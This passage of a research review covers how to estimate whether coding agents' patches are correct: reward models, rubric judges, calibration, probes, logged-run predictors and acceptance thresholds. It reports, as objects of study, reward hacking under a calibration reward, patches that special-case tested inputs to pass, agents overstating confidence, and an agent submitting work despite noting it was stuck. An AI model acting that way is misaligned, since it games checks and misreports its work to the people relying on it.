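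The final SWE-RM did well on all three measures. The researchers tested it on 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts, it had an AUROC of 0.768 and a calibration error of 0.047, and picking the highest-scoring attempt for each task raised the resolve rate from 67.0% to 74.6%. On those of the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the AUROC was 0.783, the calibration error was 0.051, and the resolve rate rose from 51.6% to 62.0%.

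Calibration depended heavily on the amount of training data. An early version trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, compared with 0.067 for one trained on 100,000. An agent trained with both SWE-RM's score and test results reached a resolve rate of 54.8%, compared with 51.8% with test results alone. The experiments don't separate the effects of discrimination and calibration, because the reward model that did badly when used to train an agent was worse at both.

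### Rubrics built from the repository

A reward model's score comes without reasons. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, used a checklist instead, which a person can read and dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explored the repository and wrote a rubric for the issue. The items covered the scope of the edits, the requirements in the issue, the integrity of the code and tests, and the expected behaviour at runtime. Each item had a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marked each item as met or unmet, using only the issue, the rubric and the patch:

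score = total weight of the items met ÷ total weight of all items

The researchers collected 16 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from each of two Qwen models. They then compared ways of choosing one patch per task. The table gives the share of chosen patches that passed the hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
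| Most similar to the other attempts | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's direct judgement of the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Hidden tests (the best possible choice) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics did better than model-written tests, even though the tests ran the code. A test has to run properly and give different results for right and wrong patches, and many presumably failed to do one or the other. In a further experiment, combining tests and rubrics worked better than using either alone. Results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points when the rubrics were written from the issue alone, without any exploration of the repository.

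For Qwen3-32B's patches, the rubric score had an AUROC of 0.886 against the hidden tests. This is higher than SWE-RM's figures, but the patches came from a weaker agent, and two much stronger models judged them. The result may not hold for a leading model's patches, because there may be no stronger model to judge them.

Patches that pass the hidden tests sometimes get low rubric scores. In one task, saving a figure in the plotting library Matplotlib could crash because a component called the renderer was missing. Qwen3-32B's patch returned an empty, zero-size box when there was no renderer, and it passed every test but scored low on the rubric. GPT-5 reviewed such disagreements on a sample of 100 tasks and classified 54% of the failed rubric items as useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It classified the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise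 mistaken. No person checked these classifications against the patches' actual behaviour.

### Calibrating a judge on tested changes

If a judge agrees with tests where tests exist, a team might use it on similar changes that have none. This is the idea behind the experiment by Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, at Meta. They use "calibration" to mean fitting a judge's prompt to known outcomes, rather than matching probabilities to frequencies. Their method works in a loop:

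1. The judge gives verdicts on changes whose outcomes are known.
2. A second model examines each wrong verdict and proposes edits to the judge's prompt. Every new reason to reject a change must come with a reason to accept one.
3. The judge tries again with the new prompt, for up to five rounds.
4. A separate set of changes decides which version of the prompt to keep.

Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 579 tasks based on changes that Meta's engineers had already merged. The researchers kept 417 patches, of which 353 passed the tests and 64 failed. They used 127 for fitting the prompt, 85 for choosing a version and 85, including 13 failures, for the final test. The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the patch and the engineers' own solution but no tests. They measured agreement with the test results by Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

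π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Fitting the prompt raised π from 0.36 to 0.60. The judge caught 64% of failing patches, up from 50%, and accepted 95% of passing patches, up from 89%. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance therefore rose from about 1.8 to 2.6. Both ratios are rough because the test set had only 13 failures.

The judge needed the engineers' solution. Without it, fitting the prompt produced a π of only 0.35 on the 85 patches used to choose a version, and the judge caught 5 of 13 failures. Another model, which was given the outcomes and could abstain, could not explain 12 of those 13 failures from the patch. Two teams of engineers also struggled when they reviewed 36 failing patches without the reference solution, and each recognised only three or four as incorrect.

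This limits the plan for scoring untested changes. A new change usually has no reference solution, so the π of 0.60 doesn't describe how well the judge would score it. Shahidi and colleagues argue that a judge fitted to tested changes can score similar untested ones, but their experiment doesn't measure this.

### Is a judge only self-report at one remove?

A sceptic could object that a judge is another language model giving its opinion, and may share the agent's blind spots. The second agents in the study by Kaddour and colleagues also assessed patches by reading them, and their AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58. The failures that engineers at Meta couldn't see also support the objection, because no judge can find evidence that isn't in the patch.

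A judge's errors can be measured on cases with known outcomes. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude models review 90 Django patches that had already passed SWE-bench's tests. After correcting labels from stronger tests, they counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as right. At high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% of the right ones. Its acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which adds to the evidence from the original tests. If 83% of patches that pass those tests are right, a patch it accepts has a 91% chance of being right, and a patch it rejects has a 34% chance.

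These reviewers could run code, so a judge that only reads it might do worse. But 32 of the 55 "wrong" patches may have failed tests that required more than the issue did, so some of the acceptances may have been justified. Two of the three researchers work for a company that develops a tool with this kind of reviewer.

A judge's measured error rates also have to be compared with the share of all patches that are unacceptable. Maddila and colleagues report that engineers found 86.7% of the patches their judge rejected unacceptable. But engineers found 77% of all the patches in the sample unacceptable, so a rejection only roughly doubled the odds that a patch was unacceptable.

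Anyone who defends self-report can give the same reply, since researchers can measure an agent's stated confidence on tested patches in the same way. When they did, stated confidence usually ranked patches poorly. SWE-RM and rubrics did better, which is a reason to trust those judges more, although the agents and tasks differed. A judge does not deserve more trust simply because it is a separate model.

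A judge's past error rates apply only while the work stays similar. In a second experiment, Shahidi and colleagues refitted a judge for an agent that makes code run faster, using records of which changes engineers had merged or abandoned. π rose from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 recent changes, but fell from 0.50 to −0.02, no better than chance, on 16 changes from an older version of the agent's workflow. The samples are small, but a team that changes its agent would need to measure the judge's error rates again.

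## Learning a confidence score from execution results

Each tested patch leaves a record of what the agent or a judge predicted and whether the tests passed. *AutoRefine* used such records to tune a judge's prompt. The same records can also be used to correct an existing confidence score, train a separate predictor, or train the model itself to state better probabilities.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling converts a score s between 0 and 1 into a probability p:

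p = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

Here logit(s) = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) is the logarithm of the odds, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns log odds back into a probability. The numbers a and b are the ones that make the past outcomes most probable. For an overconfident agent, the fit might give a = 0.5 and b = −1.2. A stated confidence of 90% then becomes 47%, 70% becomes 32%, and 50% becomes 23%.

Fitting b corrects the average forecast. At the best value of b, the differences between outcomes and corrected forecasts add up to zero, so the average forecast equals the pass rate in the data used for fitting. This is how Kaddour and colleagues could get well-calibrated probabilities from estimates that barely ranked patches. The fit doesn't change the ranking as long as a is positive, because a higher s then always gives a higher p. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores.

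A simpler method, temperature scaling, fits *a* and leaves out *b*. It can move scores towards 50% but never across it, which is a serious limit when most attempts fail. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, applied it to the token confidence of agents answering Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. The calibration error fell only from 0.686 to 0.436.

Using a single curve also assumes that a given score means the same thing for every kind of change. Lin and colleagues instead sorted code revisions into groups of similar examples and fitted a curve to each group. This improved calibration over a single curve, most clearly for revisions that respond to review comments and less so for bug and vulnerability repair. Because the groups have different curves, this method can also change how patches from different groups rank against each other, which may make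 the ranking better or worse.

### A probe on the model's internal states

A better ranking requires information that the original score lacks. One possible source is the model's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes before choosing each token. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, trained a simple predictor, called a probe, on these states:

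1. Record the state in the model's last layer at the end of each command the agent issues, leaving out the final "submit".
2. Average these states over the run.
3. Reduce the average to 64 numbers that keep most of the variation between runs.
4. Fit a logistic regression, a weighted sum passed through σ, to predict from these numbers whether the run succeeded.
5. Apply Platt scaling to the result.

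They also tried 28 measures of how far the internal state moves from step to step. The two baselines used only token probabilities. One was the average over the run after recalibration, and the other was the method of Zhang, Xiong and Wu, which uses 48 features to summarise how the probabilities change during a run.

The agents were three open models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. They attempted 200 shell tasks, 1,014 database queries and 971 short Python problems, with at most ten turns per task. Automatic checks were used to determine whether they succeeded. The probe scored each run after training only on other tasks. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the three models.

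| Task | Average token probability | 48 token-probability features | Movement of internal states | Probe on commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Database | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Python | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The probe had the highest AUROC in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The movement measures did no better on average than the 48 token-probability features, so the evidence for using internal states comes mainly from the probe.

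A recalibrated confidence score can still be poor at distinguishing correct code from incorrect code. For DeepSeek-Coder on Python, the recalibrated average token probability had a calibration error of 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. Its Brier score was 0.230, about what a constant forecast of the 35.6% success rate would get. The probe had a larger calibration error, 0.040, but a lower Brier score, 0.179, because it was better at separating correct from incorrect code, with an AUROC of 0.78.

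A probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes these internal states anyway. But it requires access to them, which users of commercial models usually don't have. It also must be retrained for each model, since internal states don't correspond between models. Mammen and colleagues did not test it on repository tasks or on larger models.

### Predictors trained on the agent's log

A log of the agent's run is easier to obtain, and *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used such logs to train one predictor of success and one of failure. The features included the number of edits, repeated commands, error messages and the text of the agent's actions, and the labels came from hidden-test results. The aim was to make benchmarks cheaper by stopping a run once its outcome was clear.

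The predictors were tested on 7,805 SWE-bench Verified runs by 16 models. For each model, they were trained on runs by the other 15. A run was stopped when either predictor reached a calibrated probability of 95%. This stopped about 35% of runs early and saved 26% of all steps, and the predictions were correct for about 95% of the stopped runs. Some features compared the run with the reference solution, which a user with a new issue wouldn't have. Removing them lowered accuracy only to 93.9%.

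These figures probably overstate what a user could expect on a new issue, because the 15 other models had attempted the same 500 tasks and the predictors could learn which tasks are easy. In *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a statistical model of task difficulty and agent ability separates solved from unsolved tasks within one agent's run with an AUROC of 0.92. Simply ranking the tasks by how often other agents solve them does equally well.

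Features of the log can also be indirect measures of difficulty. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) found that its software repair agent's patches passed 81.7% of the time when they changed one to four lines and 41.7% when they changed more than 100. Neither patch size nor run length was a significant predictor once the analysis controlled for how often other systems solved the same tasks. A large patch is still a useful warning when the difficulty of the task is unknown, but it is less useful for judging which of two attempts at the same task is right.

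### A reward for honest probabilities

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a probability p with each answer and subtract its squared error:

reward = correctness − (p − correctness)²

If q is the true chance that the answer is right, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², as for the Brier score. The expected reward is therefore:

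q − q(1 − q) − (p − q)² = q² − (p − q)²

As with the Brier score itself, the expected reward is highest when the model states its actual probability of being right, p = q. For a patch with a 35% chance of being right, stating 35% gives an expected reward of about 0.12, while stating 75% gives about −0.04. The maximum expected reward, q², grows with q, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

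The correctness term is essential because a model rewarded only by the negative squared error could get a perfect score by writing something certain to fail and stating 0%. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score, another measure that favours honest forecasts, brings this problem back even with the correctness term. An answer with a 35% chance of being right, honestly reported, would then have an expected reward of about −0.30, while a deliberate failure with a stated 0% would get 0. Deliberate failure would have the higher expected reward whenever the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

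Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training, and the calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model had learned to do more than lower its average confidence. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21 instead of 0.46. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

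On mathematics, a separate model trained to judge the first model's answers ranked answers better than the model trained with the new reward, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. On unfamiliar questions, the separate model did worse, with 0.55 compared with 0.60. A linear probe on the ordinarily trained model reached only 0.53 on those questions.

### Search tools and code interpreters

Damani and colleagues' models answered without tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how tools affect stated confidence by comparing a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in three conditions: without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning in tool use. To keep differences in accuracy from distorting the comparison, they averaged stated confidence over the questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions.

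| Tool and questions | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Web search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code interpreter, AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code interpreter, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and the code interpreter made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, whereas code can crash and show that something is wrong. Running code is only a partial check, because it can also finish without errors and give a wrong result. Even after training with the interpreter, the model was 87% to 89% confident in these wrong answers. The search questions were factual and the interpreter questions mathematical, so the subject may explain some of the difference.

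They then trained search agents with the reward from Damani and colleagues and with a variant of their own. In the original reward, a correct answer with a stated 0% earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with a stated 0%. The formula q² also gives a weak incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% adds only 0.01 to the best expected reward, compared with 0.10 under ordinary training. The new variant keeps right and wrong answers apart:

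reward for a correct answer = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − p)²)

reward for a wrong answer = −β₂p²

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero shows that, if β₁ and β₂ are equal, the model still does best by stating the probability it believes. Otherwise it does best by stating a higher or lower one.

| Reward, 3-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
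|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Separated rewards | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The model in the middle row has by far the best confidence scores but answers only about half as many questions correctly. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the same reward kept its accuracy on Natural Questions, but its accuracy on a set of unfamiliar questions fell from 40.7% to 24.4%.

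The separated reward also helped models that used a code interpreter. Calibration error fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the much harder AIME 2024. All the models had 3 to 7 billion parameters and gave short answers, so neither study shows that this training works for agents that edit repositories.

### A score that combines several signals

A team usually has more than one signal about a patch, such as whether the existing tests pass, whether the agent's own tests pass, whether static analysis gives a new warning, and how confident the agent says it is. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is the simplest way to combine them, but it overcounts signals that are wrong on the same patches.

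In the earlier example of 2,000 patches, 700 are right, and the existing suite passes 95% of right patches and 20% of wrong ones. Suppose the agent's own tests have the same rates but mostly miss the same faults as the suite, so that 208 of the 260 wrong patches that pass the suite also pass the agent's tests. Each pass alone has a likelihood ratio of 4.75. Multiplying the two ratios gives 22.6, which implies a 92% chance that a patch passing both is right. The actual chance is 75%, because about 632 right patches and 208 wrong ones pass both. Among patches that have already passed the suite, the agent's tests pass 95% of right ones and 80% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

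Logistic regression can estimate the weights together:

log odds of being right = b + w₁ × (existing tests pass) + w₂ × (agent's tests pass) + w₃ × (new warning) + w₄ × logit(stated confidence)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Multiplying likelihood ratios is the same as setting each weight from its own signal alone, whereas fitting the weights jointly gives less weight to signals that repeat each other. When the regression is fitted to the two kinds of tests in the example, it estimates about a 77% chance that a patch passing both is right. With an extra term for passing both, it would give the correct figure of 75%.

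The labels have to come from a stronger check than any of the inputs, such as further hidden tests or a careful review. If the existing test suite's result were both an input and the label, the regression would give that input all the weight and learn nothing about incorrect patches that pass the suite.

The weight a confidence score gives to agent-written tests has to be measured on real patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for generated test suites, using 82,579 patches that agents produced across 619 tasks. Such data could show how much information a passing test adds beyond the other signals.

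Some signals are useful mainly because they change how much weight another signal should get. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models that solve mathematics problems by running Python. For every model and problem set they examined, at least 15% of the errors were cases where the model ignored a correct result from its code. They added a rule that prompted the model to accept the result when the token confidence of the code was above a threshold, and to reconsider its reasoning when the confidence was below it. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models. A regression could include a similar effect through the product of token confidence and a test result.

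### Mistakes in the labels

Like SWE-RM, any score trained on test results predicts whether a patch will pass, not whether it is right. With the illustrative suite, a patch that has a chance q of being right has this chance of passing:

0.95 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q)

A perfectly calibrated 50% chance of passing the tests therefore means a 40% chance of being right, and a 30% chance of passing means only a 13% chance of being right.

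This correction works only if all wrong patches are equally likely to pass. A learned score can give a wrong patch a high rating because of features that help it pass, such as code that special-cases the tested inputs. More labels from the same tests would reinforce the mistake. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches from an early agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but had passed the tests. In training, a reward for honest probabilities takes the test result as the truth, so a model that games the tests and states 100% confidence would earn the highest possible reward.

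A team could train the predictor on thousands of ordinary test results, then fit the two parameters of Platt scaling to a few hundred patches that people or stronger tests had labeled more accurately. This would correct the average probability but not the ranking of the patches.

### New models, harnesses and repositories

How well a learned score carries over depends on what has changed, and a small average error across models does not guarantee a small error for the next one. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a predictor like that of Shi and colleagues, without the reference solution, on ten models in SWE-bench Verified, each absent from the predictor's training data. Overall, predictions of success were overconfident by only two percentage points. For GPT-5-mini, however, the predictor averaged about 97%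 confidence when it predicted success and was right 78% of the time. Correcting for the model's lower success rate left a gap of about 14 points. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the predictor made no confident predictions of success for GPT-5-mini, so this overconfidence could not be tested there.

A predictor can be less reliable with a new harness than with a new model. On TerminalBench, Shi and colleagues found that predictions of success with a calibrated probability of at least 85% were right 82% of the time when the model was new to the predictor, but only 69% of the time when the harness was. Many of the predictor's features describe the order and form of the steps in the log, which the harness determines. Predictions of failure were right more often, 88% of the time with a new model and 92% with a new harness.

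*Model or Scaffold?* finds a similar loss when predicting an agent's overall resolve rate. The typical error was 4.6 points when the data already included the agent's combination of model and harness, and 11.2 points when it included only the model or only the harness. When it included neither, the method could only predict the average.

There is less evidence on new repositories. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 499 attempts in 12 repositories to forecast whether an agent would find the files it needed to change. For repositories left out of the fitting, the AUROC was 0.481, no better than chance. This forecast came before the agent had done anything, so a score that uses test results may work better on new repositories.

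Sometimes a predictor applied to new tasks can still rank answers but gives inaccurate probabilities. Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained their 48-feature predictor on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. The AUROC was 0.645, the same as for a predictor trained on the exam itself, but the calibration error was 0.504 instead of 0.031. Refitting Platt scaling on results from the new tasks should remove much of that error. With even 50 results, the estimated success rate on those tasks would usually be within about 7 percentage points of the true one.

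Training on varied tasks also improves calibration. A version trained on seven sets of questions had a calibration error of 0.118 on GAIA, a test of general assistants that was not in its training data, compared with 0.142 for a version trained on GAIA. It was slightly worse at ranking successes above failures, with an AUROC of 0.647 compared with 0.686. A language model supplied the labels in these experiments and none of the tests involved repositories, so a general score for coding agents remains untested.

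## When to accept, test further or hand over to a person

Whether to merge a patch depends on how likely it is to be correct, how much effort a review takes and how much damage a wrong patch would do, so even a well-calibrated probability of correctness isn't enough to decide.

### The acceptance threshold

Let p be the probability that a patch is right, R the cost of a person's review, and L the extra cost of accepting a wrong patch instead of catching it in review. Suppose for now that a review catches every error. Accepting without review has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, while reviewing costs R whether the patch is right or wrong. Accepting is therefore cheaper when:

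(1 − p) × L < R

p > 1 − R ÷ L

If a review takes 30 minutes and a wrong patch causes five hours of extra work, the threshold is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 5, or 90%.

The rule works only if p is accurate. Suppose an agent states 92% confidence in every patch but succeeds 35% of the time. At 92%, the expected loss from accepting a patch would be 0.4 hours, slightly less than the time a review takes, so the user accepts. The actual expected loss is 0.65 × 5, or 3.25 hours. Recalibrating the score to 35% would prevent this, but the user would then have to review every patch.

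L varies far more than R. In the disputed sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, users typically needed only a few more messages to resolve a false claim, but a fault that nobody notices for a month can do much more harm.

Reviews also miss errors. If a review catches a share c of wrong patches, the threshold becomes 1 − R ÷ (c × L). With c at 50%, the threshold drops from 90% to 80%. It drops because a review that misses half the errors is worth less of a person's time, not because the patches are safer.

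### When another test is worth its cost

A further test saves a reviewer's time or prevents a loss only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a user can run one more test suite, which passes 95% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones, and a person reviews every patch that fails it. The table assumes the same 30-minute review and five-hour loss.

| Chance of being right beforehand | Cheaper choice without the test | Chance after a pass | Choice after a pass | Average saving per patch |
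|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Review | 72% | Review | None |
| 60% | Review | 88% | Review | None |
| 80% | Review | 95% | Accept | 12 minutes |
| 90% | Either | 98% | Accept | 20 minutes |
| 95% | Accept | 99% | Accept | 9 minutes |
| 99% | Accept | 99.8% | Accept | Under 1 minute |

Suppose 100 patches each have an 80% chance of being right. Reviewing them all takes 50 hours. With the test, 76 right patches and 4 wrong ones pass, and accepting all 80 loses 20 hours because of the wrong ones. Reviewing the 20 that fail takes another 10 hours. The total is 30 hours instead of 50, a saving of 12 minutes per patch, so the test is worth running if it takes less time than that.

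The saving is largest near the threshold, where either result matters most. A patch with a 35% chance of being right would need a pass with a likelihood ratio of about 17 to reach 90%. Two suites with independent errors would have a combined ratio of 22.6 and save about 2.5 minutes per patch, even though neither saves any time alone. If the suites mostly miss the same faults, as in the earlier example where a patch that passed both had a 75% chance of being right, adding the second saves no time.

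A failing test can also save time, because the patch can go back to the agent before anyone reads it. At 35%, about 54% of patches would fail. But passing after several attempts is weaker evidence than passing on the first try.

### Selective acceptance

Selective acceptance means accepting only the patches that score above a threshold and withholding or reviewing the rest. Raising the threshold reduces the number of patches accepted and, if the score ranks patches well, the share of accepted patches that are wrong. If the ranking is no better than chance, that share stays the same at every threshold.

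The trade-off differs between models even with the same method. Ravuri and Amarasinghe set a separate threshold for each model on LiveCodeBench, so that the share of tasks the model answered correctly matched its ordinary accuracy. GPT-4o answered 36.9% of tasks correctly and 4.1% incorrectly, so about one in ten of its answers was wrong. GPT-4.1 answered 66.5% correctly and 9.5% incorrectly, or about one wrong answer in eight. Claude 3 Haiku answered 21.7% correctly and 12.3% incorrectly, so more than a third of its answers were wrong.

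Such error rates need a clear denominator. GPT-4.1 gave wrong answers on more than twice as many tasks as GPT-4o, but it also gave far more answers, so its answers were nearly as reliable. Someone deciding whether to use an accepted program needs to know what share of accepted programs are wrong. Dividing by all tasks instead can make that risk look smaller.

### CodeRefuser

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, present CodeRefuser, a method for refusing tasks that a model probably can't solve. It also uses agreement between programs, but sets its thresholds with a statistical guarantee:

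1. Ask the model for 64 programs and 64 tests for the task.
2. Discard tests on which too many of the programs crash. Then discard a limited number of those on which the programs' outputs differ most.
3. Group the programs that give the same outputs on the remaining tests.
4. Accept the task if at least one group contains a large enough share of the programs. An alternative version refuses it if the entropy across groups is too high.
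5. Choose the thresholds for steps 2 and 4 on a calibration set, a collection of tasks that have official tests.

Step 2 includes filtering because models often write tests with invalid inputs. If a task asks for the nth Fibonacci number and a test uses a negative n, one good program might raise an error, another might return 0 and a third might run until it crashes. Without the filter, these differences could be mistaken for different interpretations of the task.

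For step 5, Zhou and colleagues define the risk of an accepted task as the chance that three of the model's programs, drawn at random, are all wrong. If c of n programs are right, this is:

H@3 = (n − c)(n − c − 1)(n − c − 2) ÷ (n(n − 1)(n − 2))

A refused task has a risk of zero. For each combination of thresholds, a statistical test checks whether the average risk on the calibration set is low enough to conclude that the true average is below a chosen limit. The test corrects for the number of combinations tried, because when many are tried, one could look safe by luck.

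With the paper's default settings, there is at least a 90% chance that the calibration yields thresholds with an average risk of at most 0.2 on new tasks. The underlying theorem limits only this average, though the paper sometimes describes the limit as applying to each task. Refused tasks count as zero risk, so a rule that refuses half of all tasks could have an average risk of 0.4 on the ones it accepts and still meet the limit. A single task meets the limit even if each program has only about a 42% chance of being right, since 0.58³ is about 0.2. The guarantee therefore falls far short of the 90% that the user in the earlier example needs before merging a single patch without review.

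The guarantee also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested the method without this assumption by calibrating it on MBPP and applying it to HumanEval. The table gives its precision on HumanEval, which is the share of refused tasks whose actual risk was above 0.2.

| Model | Best of the other methods | CodeRefuser | CodeRefuser, calibrated on MBPP |
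|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 49% | 72% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 24% | 73% | 41% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 78% | 92% | 92% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 41% | 61% | 72% |

Zhou and colleagues report no significant decline from changing the calibration set. The results for three of the models are consistent with this, but Qwen's precision fell from 73% to 41%. Filtering the tests raised Qwen's precision from 44% to 73%.

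Precision doesn't show how many tasks CodeRefuser accepts when it should refuse them. With Qwen, it refused only about 42% of the tasks it should have, a figure inferred from the published scores. But to meet the same risk limit on MBPP with Qwen, CodeRefuser refused about 30% of all tasks, while a rule based on token probabilities refused over 80%.

The method compares outputs, so it needs tasks with one correct output per input. It therefore suits short functions better than repository work, where 64 attempts per task would also be expensive.

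### Retries when the model is uncertain

A low score could also trigger a correction while the agent is still working. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent use its uncertainty to decide whether to read more files, commit to a fix or ask the user, and that it undo a step that makes it less certain. This requires a score that drops more when a run is going badly, but in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell about equally in good and bad runs.

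*Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper by Almeida, Dasari and colleagues, describes a method that estimates uncertainty at each step of a run, carries it forward to later steps, and has the agent redo steps when confidence is low. In tests with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on the repository tasks of SWE-Rebench, the share of tasks solved on the first submission rose by up to 15.6 percentage points, and runs took 1.2 to 3 times as long. Some of that gain could come from the extra attempts alone. A comparison with redoing the same number of randomly chosen steps would show how much the uncertainty score contributes.

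A second study, from an ICML 2026 workshop, shares three researchers with the first but reaches a more negative conclusion. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) had three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters write short Python programs. A model could rewrite its program up to five times, stopping under one policy when a probe on its internal state indicated low uncertainty, and under the other when the program passed the tests.

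| Change in share solved | Retry when uncertain | Retry when tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HumanEval | −10 points | +6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, HumanEval | −3 points | +6 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, HumanEval | −3 points | +26 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BigCodeBench | −3 points | +10 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, BigCodeBench | −4 points | +8 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, BigCodeBench | +6 points | +20 points |

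Uncertainty can make results worse because a retry sometimes replaces a right program with a wrong one. If a share f of the flagged programs are right and a new attempt is right with probability g, replacing them changes the overall success rate by:

share of programs flagged × (g − f)

A weak score flags many right programs, so f stays close to the model's ordinary success rate. The model wrote its first program by choosing the most probable tokens and its retries by random sampling, which probably lowered g. The only gain came from DeepSeek on BigCodeBench, where 18% of the first programs were right, so retrying could replace few right programs with wrong ones.

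However, the comparison is much too favourable to tests. The retries stopped when a program passed the same tests that graded it, so f was zero and the policy couldn't lower the score. In practice, an agent has only the visible tests or tests it wrote itself, and some programs that pass them are wrong. The HumanEval results also come from only 31 problems, so failing one more problem lowers the score by 3 points.

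The two studies may be compatible. An agent that redoes a step in a repository gets new output from its environment, which may expose a mistake. In the second study, uncertainty triggered new attempts by the small models, but they got no feedback between attempts.

### Agents that ask for help

Retrying can't solve some problems, because a person has to supply the missing information or permission. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps. They altered 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks so that each had three to five obstacles, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two contradictory requirements. The agent could discover most of these obstacles only after starting work. It could use a tool to ask a simulated person for help, but the person answered only questions about the obstacles.

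The table covers the software tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts passed.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Obstacles it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

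Agents solved far fewer tasks partly because the test required them to resolve every obstacle to pass. An agent with an independent 36% chance of asking about each of four obstacles would ask about all four less than 2% of the time. The share of obstacles an agent asked about is a better guide to ordinary work, where a request may have just one gap. On the software tasks, that share was below 40% for every model.

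Models also failed to act on doubts they had expressed. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Training can improve this. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks.

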